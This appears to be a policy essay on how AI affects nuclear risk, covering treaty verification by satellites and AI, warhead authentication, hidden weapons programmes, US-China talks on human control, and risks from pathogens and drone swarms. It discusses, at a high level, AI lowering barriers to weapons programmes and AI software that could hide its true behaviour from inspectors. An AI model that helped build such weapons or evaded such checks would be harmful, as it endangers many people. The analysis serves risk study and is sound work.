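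### What satellites can count

Satellites avoid some of this problem because they can observe a country without its permission. Coe and Vaynman think satellites made the first limits on long-range missiles possible. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, when satellites were still poor, and the similar SALT I talks succeeded in 1972.

Commercial satellites can now do much of the work of monitoring nuclear forces. Private researchers used them to find 320 new missile silos in China in 2021, as Korda recounts in *Eyes in the Sky* (2026). In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the American government was still highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits.

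Morić and Korda propose a treaty that relies on satellites instead of inspectors. Each country would open chosen silos, or uncover the warheads on a chosen missile, while the other's satellites passed overhead. Radar satellites would watch the air bases. An AI program would find, classify and count the bombers, and sharper cameras would then read codes painted on them.

The counting step already works, at least as a demonstration. Morić and Korda show it on 2020 radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian bomber base, but don't report its accuracy, which would matter a great deal in a treaty. If a program checked 500 sites every day and made one false alarm in 1,000 checks, it would wrongly flag cheating about 180 times a year. Analysts could investigate that many cases, but a government that wanted to leave the treaty would always have a suspicious one to cite.

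Satellites could also watch the storage sites. Analysts can compare radar signals from two passes to find vehicle tracks that ordinary cameras miss. They found military tracks this way near the Russian town of Yelnya before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Morić and Korda propose laying metal chains across the access roads, since a truck would shift them, and putting concrete blocks in front of the bunkers to slow any removal. AI could then alert analysts to unusual changes.

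Satellites can't distinguish a real warhead from a dummy, and Morić and Korda accept that a country might move a few weapons without anyone noticing. They argue that a secret stockpile would have to be large to have any military value, and would therefore be hard to hide. This argument is reasonable for today's arsenals, but not for a treaty that allowed each country only 50 warheads. Satellites and AI could therefore help a lot in stopping arsenals from growing, but less in eliminating them.

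### Recognising a warhead without learning its design

A treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads would need a way to check that an object sent for dismantlement was a real warhead. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), the inspectors must not learn even what materials it contains or how much of each. Such details could help other countries build better bombs or help an enemy model the weapon.

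One solution is a zero-knowledge protocol, which proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a genuine warhead would add 700 counts to a radiation detector. Its owner secretly starts the detector at 300, so the inspector sees only the agreed total of 1,000. The owner could cheat by choosing a starting number that suited a fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two detectors, and the inspector picks at random which to use on the suspect object and which to use on a warhead known to be real. An owner who cheats has a 50% chance of being caught each round, and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through ten rounds undetected. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes researchers who tested such a method as saying that "sensitive information is never measured and so does not need to be hidden".

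These methods usually need a genuine warhead of the same design for comparison. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu et al., 2025) proposes using AI to remove that requirement. The team, at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, trained a neural network on simulated measurements to recognise real warheads of any design. But according to The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025), the team had overcome only the first of several obstacles, and it withheld its data because warhead designs are secret. Outsiders therefore can't judge how accurate the method is.

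Some of the most practical recent work uses no AI. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that fires neutrons through an object. Different isotopes absorb neutrons of different energies, and slower neutrons take longer to arrive, so a full record of arrival times would reveal what the object was made of. The device instead counts only the neutrons that arrive in two agreed time windows and displays the total on a row of lights. A uranium foil of secret thickness further disguises the counts.

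Kowitt and colleagues' device could tell plates of highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a warhead part, from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. It has about 500 ordinary electronic components, big enough for both sides to X-ray, and only 15 of them handle the full signal. The team avoided computer chips because a chip may contain millions of parts too small for an X-ray to show, and either side could have hidden something among them. They still have to work out how both countries would certify the detector, the cables and the supply of parts.

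AI runs on some of the most complicated chips ever made, so it is poorly suited to use in the same room as a warhead. It is more useful outside that room, for analyzing data that both sides already have.

### Following uranium and plutonium

A bomb can be assembled in a small laboratory, but making the uranium or plutonium for it usually takes a large plant, so international inspectors concentrate on the material. They also get tips about secret sites from national intelligence agencies, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023).

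Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, report that the organisation responsible for the nuclear test ban already uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, and that intelligence agencies use similar software to spot illegal purchases in trade records. Other tools have worked only in simulations. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) uses radioactive debris to estimate the explosive yield of nuclear tests below one ton of TNT. Its models were trained on 66 million simulated measurements and have not been tested on real ones.

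Old material may be harder to account for than new material. If a country had made 100 tonnes of plutonium during the Cold War, a 1% error in its records would leave a tonne unaccounted for, enough for about 200 warheads at 5 kilograms each. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024) explores one way to check such records, by working out what a reactor did decades ago from the waste it left behind. Better methods could shrink the error, but they would have to account for 99.9% of the plutonium to rule out 20 hidden warheads.

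AI could also help cheats. Allison and Herzog expect it to replace some of the expertise that a secret weapons programme needs, and 3D printing to make the factories smaller and less conspicuous. They score the ability to hide a programme at 20 today and the ability to detect one at 50. The scores are only a way to organise the argument, but they illustrate how quickly the balance could change. If the hiding score doubled every three years and the detection score rose once, by 10 points, hiding would overtake detection in less than five years.

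Their pessimism is mostly about institutions. Companies constantly improve general-purpose AI, but inspection agencies tend to get new tools after a scandal, and useful software may go unused for years while officials argue about secrecy and testing. Governments could change this by paying for detection tools in advance and agreeing on rules for their use.

### Better bargains and binding promises

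The 1987 INF Treaty, which abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, shows how much a clever inspection plan can achieve. In the early 1980s the United States demanded the right to inspect any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not give Soviet inspectors the same access to American sites. The final treaty allowed permanent monitoring of far fewer places. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the equipment that made this easier by using neutron emissions to tell banned missiles from permitted ones.

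AI might find more such solutions by searching thousands of combinations of limits and inspections, but nobody has shown that it can do this for a nuclear treaty. Each government would have to tell the AI which secrets it most wanted to protect, and would still have reasons to exaggerate.

AI might also act as the inspector. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could look at everything and report only whether a country was complying, but they note that each side may suspect it of bias or spying. An AI could examine a country's secret records on a computer inside that country and answer yes or no, and the country could then erase it. Both governments would still have to trust the software and the chips, the problem that led Kowitt and colleagues to give up on computers.

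*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a simpler method, in which a country uses cryptographic commitments to list all its warheads in a form that others can't read and that it can't secretly change later. Inspectors could ask the country to unlock a few entries at random, then compare them with what was in the bunkers. Any warhead without an entry would be proof of cheating. This would make a false declaration riskier, though inspectors would still have to find a hidden warhead to detect the cheating.

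The most ambitious idea is that AI systems could make promises that governments can't. A government may change its mind, but two programs could check each other's code, and each could follow the rule "disarm if the other's code contains this same rule". In theory this would solve the commitment problem described earlier. In practice, people can't yet predict a large AI model's behavior by examining it, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements inspectors use on missiles. A country could also show its rival one model and run a different one.

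An even more basic obstacle is that the promise would bind a government only if it couldn't overrule the AI, so leaders would have to give up some control over their own nuclear weapons. That conflicts with the principle that people should always make these decisions.

### Surveillance also finds targets

The most serious objection to relying on AI for verification is that the satellites and software used to count a country's missiles could also help an enemy destroy them. An attacker would use much the same tools to hunt for mobile launchers.

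Morić and Korda's plan avoids part of the problem by checking weapons at their bases and in port. Mobile launchers would carry markings at their bases but could go on patrol without them, and submarines would be displayed in port. This would help verify how many weapons exist, as a treaty requires, without revealing where all of them are at a particular moment, which an attacker would need to know. But Morić and Korda also hope that satellites will one day continuously watch all the traffic around storage sites, and satellites that can do that could probably also follow a launcher as it leaves.

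Better surveillance could therefore make both cheating harder and deep cuts less acceptable. A country that wants 50 warheads to survive any attack needs 100 if it expects to lose half its arsenal, and 500 if AI raises the expected loss to 90%. SIPRI (2022) discusses proposals for "minimal nuclear deterrence", which assume that a small arsenal is enough to deter an attack. That assumption depends on the weapons being hard to find.

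However, governments will probably build these satellites anyway, because they want to find targets. If so, refusing a treaty would not make a country's launchers safer. A treaty could even help if it limited the most dangerous kinds of tracking, such as following submarines at sea, while protecting the satellites that count silos. The trade-off is worse for inspections on the ground, because refusing them does keep secrets.

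### Can governments limit AI itself?

If AI makes nuclear forces vulnerable, a nuclear treaty may have to cover AI too. Jane Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think this would be extremely difficult. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses look almost identical and it is spreading through the whole economy and the armed forces. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's army, but to check what an AI model was for, they might need to see its training data, its algorithms and the military systems that used it.

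Vaynman and Volpe conclude that governments should try to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI and stop trying to limit AI. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies. Its members would put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on separate hardware and audit one another. Members would sell military AI only to countries that followed the same rules.

Companies might join for commercial reasons. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of the American chemical industry, which supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because staying out could have cost it $600 million a year in sales. But a country could cheat by leaving the watermark off a system, and the audits would then run into the secrecy problem that the cartel was supposed to avoid.

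Their plan also depends on three demanding conditions: no country can keep a secret lead for long, cheating can't bring a large advantage, and the first country to reach AGI can't use it to eliminate its rivals. These conditions could hold among several AI powers of similar strength, but they would fail in the case Pimpale worries about, where one country is years ahead.

Other researchers are more hopeful about checking AI from outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that satellites can spot data centres under construction and detect heat from those in use, although they probably can't tell which ones are used for AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes adding inspections, cameras and whistleblower protections, which might still work if a country split its computing among many small sites. These methods could reveal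 how much computing a country does, but much less about whether it was using the results to look for submarines.

### Would the leader agree?

Even perfect verification would not give the strongest country a reason to sign a treaty. Pimpale argues that a country with a large lead would gain nothing from limiting satellites, interceptors or the computing power available for military research, because only the country behind needs the protection. In his view, arms control has worked only when the burdens were similar on both sides.

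The historical part of this claim is too strong. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan only three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes governments pursuing treaties for several reasons at once, including to gain an advantage, and finds such mixed motives in the Nixon administration's work on the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. A country leading in AI might accept limits on its interceptors if its rival gave up many warheads in return.

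The leader would also share some of the gains. It would spend less on weapons, and its rival would have less reason to attack before the lead became decisive. The rival would also have less reason to put its missiles on hair-trigger alert, which would lower the risk of an accidental war that would destroy the leader's cities too.

Pimpale's argument is weakest before anyone knows who will lead. Suppose a country values dominating its rival at 10, being dominated at -100, and a treaty that prevents both at zero. It should prefer the treaty unless it is more than 91% sure of winning. Once the race is nearly over, the leader will be that sure. So the best time to negotiate is before the transition, although the treaty would then have to hold through a period when one side might no longer need it.

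### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have put very little in writing so far. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026. The channel could help if, for example, one country's software attacked the other's networks by mistake, but it doesn't limit any weapons.

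The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

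If Bessent's account is right, the promise is broader than the one the two countries made in 2024, which concerned only nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer. An officer who has 30 seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is involved in the decision but may have no real control over it. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association points out that governments have no agreed definition of human control and no way to hold each other to it.

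Satellites can't help with this, because a command centre looks the same from above whether a person or a program is making the decisions. Kimball would start with a formal and preferably binding commitment by the main nuclear powers to keep people in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also wants technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers in command systems that would stop an AI from taking steps that could lead to nuclear escalation.

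## Would new weapons replace the nuclear danger or add to it?

AI-driven research could produce weapons that no nuclear treaty covers. These could affect the danger of nuclear war in three ways:

- Substitution means that nuclear weapons become obsolete and the danger moves to other arms.
- Addition means that the new danger exists alongside the old one.
- Interaction means that the new weapons make nuclear war itself more likely.

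The table shows what the annual risks might be in each case. The first row uses the median expert's estimate for a nuclear war that kills more than 10 million people, and the other rows are invented.

| | Nuclear war | Equally deadly war with new weapons only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.24% | 0% | 0.24% |
| Substitution | 0.02% | 0.4% | 0.42% |
| Addition | 0.24% | 0.4% | 0.64% |
| Interaction | 0.44% | 0.2% | 0.64% |

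With substitution, the risk of nuclear war falls by more than 90% while the risk of a catastrophic war rises by three-quarters. One forecaster could therefore predict that AI will reduce nuclear risk and another that it will make the world more dangerous, and both could be right. In the last row, half of the wars fought with new weapons turn nuclear. The total risk is the same as with addition, but the nuclear risk is nearly twice as high.

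The table leaves out terrorism and laboratory accidents because they are not wars. It also does not account for how many people would die. Ord thinks nuclear war would be far from certain to end civilisation, but a disease that killed almost everyone might end it, and could matter more than nuclear war even if it were less likely.

### A century of research in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. The world's research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that the amount of work AI can do grows about 25-fold, because each year models become ten times more efficient to run and companies have 2.5 times as much computing power to run them. If AI's research effort matched that of all human researchers and then kept growing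 at this rate, the combined effort would be 13 times as large a year later. Technological progress would speed up by less than that, because many experiments can't be hurried.

They illustrate the effect on decisions by imagining the century after 1925 at ten times the speed. The United States would have bombed Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks".

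MacAskill and Moorhouse list engineered pathogens, drone swarms, much larger nuclear arsenals and atomically precise manufacturing, which would build objects molecule by molecule as Gubrud's assemblers would. They think such destructive technologies would significantly raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years. That risk includes every kind of catastrophe, so it could rise even if nuclear risk fell.

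The nuclear item on the list is mostly about how bad a war would be. An industry a thousand times larger could build far more warheads. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities cools the whole planet. They think a war with today's arsenals probably wouldn't cause a catastrophic one, but a war with vastly larger arsenals might. Some climate scientists, including Alan Robock, think today's arsenals are already large enough to cause one.

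### Could anything else do a nuclear weapon's job?

Governments keep nuclear weapons mainly to deter attack. To replace them, a new weapon would have to survive an enemy's first strike, hit the right country, and be well enough known in advance for the enemy to fear it.

Engineered pathogens do badly on all of these measures except survival. A contagious disease could spread back to the country that released it, and a government that revealed its pathogen would help its enemies prepare a vaccine. A pathogen also could not disarm a nuclear power, because it works slowly and would not reach submarine crews at sea. Fearon thinks mutual deterrence, arms control and the difficulty of protecting one's own population all discourage states from using biological weapons. He thinks it would be hard, though not impossible, for AI to design a disease that harmed only chosen targets.

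The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because its nuclear weapons already deterred attack. The Soviet Union, however, signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly ran a huge programme to develop them while also enlarging its nuclear arsenal. So a government that already has nuclear weapons may still want other weapons that can kill millions.

Drone swarms are more useful to a military planner because they can choose their targets. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a large aircraft hangar could hold one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth. They allow each drone a box measuring 4 by 4 by 2 centimetres but give its volume as 16 cubic centimetres instead of 32. With the correct volume, eight billion boxes would fill about 256,000 cubic metres and still just fit in the hangar, which holds roughly 260,000. Delivering the drones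 would be harder than storing them, because such a small machine carries little energy and something larger would have to bring it close to its victim.

Swarms of flying drones might help disarm a rival by attacking mobile launchers, bombers and command posts, but they can't reach submerged submarines. Whether a country can defend itself against swarms depends on what the attacker wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that building a swarm is currently much cheaper than protecting against one. Fearon expects AI-guided drones to favour the defender, because an army has to expose itself as it advances to take territory. Drones could therefore make it easier to kill a country's people, even if they also make the country harder to conquer.

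Of the technologies on this list, atomically precise manufacturing is the most likely to make nuclear weapons obsolete, though it is probably also the least likely to arrive soon. It could in principle be used to make weapons that deter, weapons that disarm an opponent and weapons that only destroy. Living cells already assemble proteins molecule by molecule, so some version of it is possible, but nobody knows how long a general-purpose version would take to develop. Nobody can say much about defences until it is clearer what the weapons would be.

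Governments seem more likely to replace their nuclear weapons if defences can stop those weapons than if a better weapon appears. Without such defences, a government that acquired drone swarms would have little reason to give up the missiles that protect it from invasion.

### How a war with new weapons could turn nuclear

A country that suffered a terrible biological or drone attack might have no comparable way to retaliate except with nuclear weapons. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review kept open the option of nuclear retaliation for very serious non-nuclear attacks. Such a threat may prevent some attacks, but it is dangerous when it is unclear who is responsible, because a government could blame a rival for a disease that a terrorist released or that leaked from a laboratory.

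Drones could also cause escalation without killing many people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a country attacked by small autonomous weapons might threaten military force to stop them. Drones near that country's missiles could look like the start of a disarming attack, as with Gubrud's insect-sized machines.

Cyberweapons might make leaders more reckless or more careful. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems. Fearon thinks that if both sides worry about this, neither will trust a complicated operation to work, which could discourage both from attacking. The greater danger is therefore that a leader wrongly believes his own systems are safe.

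Rendall and colleagues also think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They accept that AI could make more rational decisions than people. But a system meant to make retaliation certain has to launch even when restraint would be wiser.

### Weapons in many hands

Fearon, who expects nuclear deterrence to survive, argues that the larger danger is AI giving individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction. If everyone could make and release a deadly, highly infectious disease, some of the world's 8 billion people would try.

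The risk depends heavily on how many people are able to release such a disease. Suppose that each year one person in 10 million would do so if they could. If 10,000 people had the ability, the chance of a release would be about 0.1% a year. If 10 million people had it, the chance would be about 63%. Deterrence would do little to lower these figures, because a small group has no cities to threaten and some attackers expect to die.

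Fearon notes that non-state groups have had trouble producing and delivering biological and chemical weapons on a large scale. A contagious disease would remove part of this obstacle, so his argument is strongest for biological weapons. He is more cautious about nuclear weapons, saying that AI might begin to spread access to them, or at least to radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

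### What stands between a country and a bomb

The plants that produced uranium and plutonium for the first atomic bombs took more than 80% of the Manhattan Project's budget. The Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs, took about 4%, so an AI that did all of the laboratory's work for free would have saved little of the total.

Later programmes could use cheaper methods, but uranium and plutonium are still the main obstacle, according to *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Bajema and Zarka spent a year surveying and interviewing experts about the next five to ten years. They think AI could make nuclear weapons development more efficient by helping with design, simulations and supply chains, but would not make the weapons more accessible, because it cannot replace nuclear material or practical experience.

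The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, also emphasises physical barriers. Its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) contrasts nuclear weapons with biological weapons and cyberattacks, which lack comparable barriers. AI companies have an interest in this conclusion, but independent specialists broadly agree with it.

Robots could weaken these barriers much more than chatbots can. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to need less human experience if it gains capable robots and begins to advance science on its own. Both should have happened by the end of the transition, so their reassuring forecast may not apply then. The table gives rough judgments of how much each kind of AI would lower the barriers.

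| Barrier | AI that only gives advice | AI that also runs cheap, capable factories |
|---|---|---|
| Design knowledge | Lower | Lower |
| Practical experience | Somewhat lower | Much lower |
| Producing uranium or plutonium | Slightly lower | Lower for states, still high for small groups |
| Keeping the programme secret | Uncertain | Uncertain |

A state could use automated factories to replace thousands of skilled workers. A terrorist group would still need materials, land and energy, and would have to hide everything from the police, so it would probably find stealing nuclear material easier than making it. According to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), a group might be able to build a crude device using public information, but getting the material is the main bottleneck. Guarding existing stocks of nuclear material should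 therefore do more to stop nuclear terrorism than trying to keep old physics secret.

Allison and Herzog are more worried about states. AI companies train general-purpose models on mathematics, coding and science because customers pay for those skills, some of which would also help a weapons programme. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery expects states to struggle to absorb such technologies, as they have with others. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is so common that most countries will already have people who can use it well.

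They also modelled how often a secret weapons programme might escape detection. They assumed ten technically advanced countries without nuclear weapons each have a 0.5% chance of starting a secret programme each year. In some versions, more countries try when hiders have a large advantage, which raises the combined rate up to fourfold. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

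| Ability to hide a programme doubles every | Usual improvements in detection | Large, early improvements | Usual improvements, more countries tempted | Large improvements, more countries tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | almost 0% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection works very well when AI advances slowly and hardly at all when it advances fast, unless more countries are tempted. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the score for hiding can rise from 20 to 120, while the score for detection reaches only 82 even after the large improvements. If the physical size of a nuclear plant limited the hiding score to 70, the same equations would give about 4% in the bottom row instead of 32%. Whether AI can help a country hide a large plant therefore matters more than how quickly AI improves at nuclear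 physics.

### Would countries that fall behind want the bomb?

The ten countries in the model already know how to make nuclear material, so building a bomb is mainly a political decision for them. AI could make building one more tempting. If a rival's automated army made a country's tanks and aircraft useless, a few nuclear weapons might cost less than building its own AI industry. They could also deter an invasion the country could not otherwise stop, much as North Korea's do now.

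Trying to build a nuclear bomb is dangerous because an enemy may attack before the bomb is ready. Suppose a country without nuclear weapons faces a 1% chance of invasion each year, or 26% over 30 years, and having a bomb would prevent an invasion. If building one takes eight years and brings a 5% chance of attack each year, the country has a 34% chance of being attacked before it succeeds. The programme is then not worth the risk, assuming such an attack would be as bad as an invasion. If automated factories cut the programme to two years, the chance of an attack during the programme falls to about 10%, and the country might decide to build even though the threat of invasion has not grown.

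The war with Iran supports both choices. The United States and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities that were open to international inspectors, and justified the war as a way to stop Iran from getting a bomb. One government might conclude that seeking nuclear weapons is too dangerous, and another that it should finish building them quickly and in secret.

The attacks also put pressure on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. At their review conference in New York in April and May 2026, its members failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. In *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, published by the German foreign-policy institute SWP, Horovitz and Schneider (2026) reject the view that this failure was catastrophic for the treaty. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further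 away* (2026) expresses more concern that pressure to acquire nuclear weapons will grow before the next review conference in 2031. If Lifland and colleagues are roughly right about AI research, the technical barriers could already be much lower by then.

Even a country that succeeded in building nuclear weapons would have reason to doubt their value. It would probably keep its first few weapons at a handful of sites, and its rivals would have better tools for finding them than ever before. It might therefore rely on launch on warning, which brings a risk of accidental war. An AI power could also discourage other countries from building nuclear weapons by offering them protection. South Korea and Taiwan dropped their weapons programmes in the 1970s and 1980s under pressure from the United States, which they relied on for their security. A leading AI power could threaten to withhold chips and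 models as well as troops.

If three more countries built weapons anyway, the number of pairs of nuclear states would rise from 36 to 66. Many pairs, such as Britain and France, pose almost no danger. But countries with a threatening neighbour are the most likely to build a bomb, so the new pairs could be more dangerous than average.

### Could AI shrink both dangers?

In the hopeful case, AI gives countries other ways to protect themselves, makes secret weapons harder to build, and leaves everyone with more to lose. If Fearon is right that drones favour the defender, a small country could stop an invasion without nuclear weapons. AI powers might sell it those defences if it promised not to build a bomb. The defences would work less well against a rival that could bombard the country's cities from a distance.

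Defence against disease also looks possible, because several imperfect measures can work together. An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would normally infect six others, and cleaner air, masks and early isolation each halved that number, the three together would reduce it to 0.75, whereas one alone would leave it at three. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors, stocks of protective equipment and systems to track new pathogens.

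*An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2026) adds AI tools for monitoring disease, developing treatments and tracing where a pathogen came from. Better tracing would help deter governments from launching biological attacks and make nuclear retaliation against the wrong country less likely. It would do much less to stop an attacker who wanted to die or be caught.

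The hardest part is getting the defences ready in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up computational biology more than drug development, which depends on slow experiments. Developing a weapon would take experiments too, but designs for new pathogens could still arrive well before tested medicines. Masks and clean air work against many diseases, so governments can prepare them without knowing which one is coming.

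Governments and companies can also limit access to dangerous AI. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted public access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). Similar restrictions on biological or nuclear abilities would gain time, but only until someone released a comparable model without restrictions. Fearon thinks the United States and China could have a shared interest in preventing such releases, as Washington and Moscow did in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Biology would be harder to control because much of the same research is useful in medicine.

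Closer surveillance could catch people trying to make weapons in secret. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that the same tools would help authoritarian governments find and silence their opponents. A country might have to accept much less privacy to lower the risk from a handful of people.

Wealth is a less reliable protection. It could pay for all these defences and ease some disputes over resources, but the nuclear powers include some of the world's richest countries as well as one of its poorest. Greater wealth would also do little to dissuade someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible. Against that threat, money helps mainly if governments spend it on clean air, protective equipment and secure storage of nuclear material before an attack.
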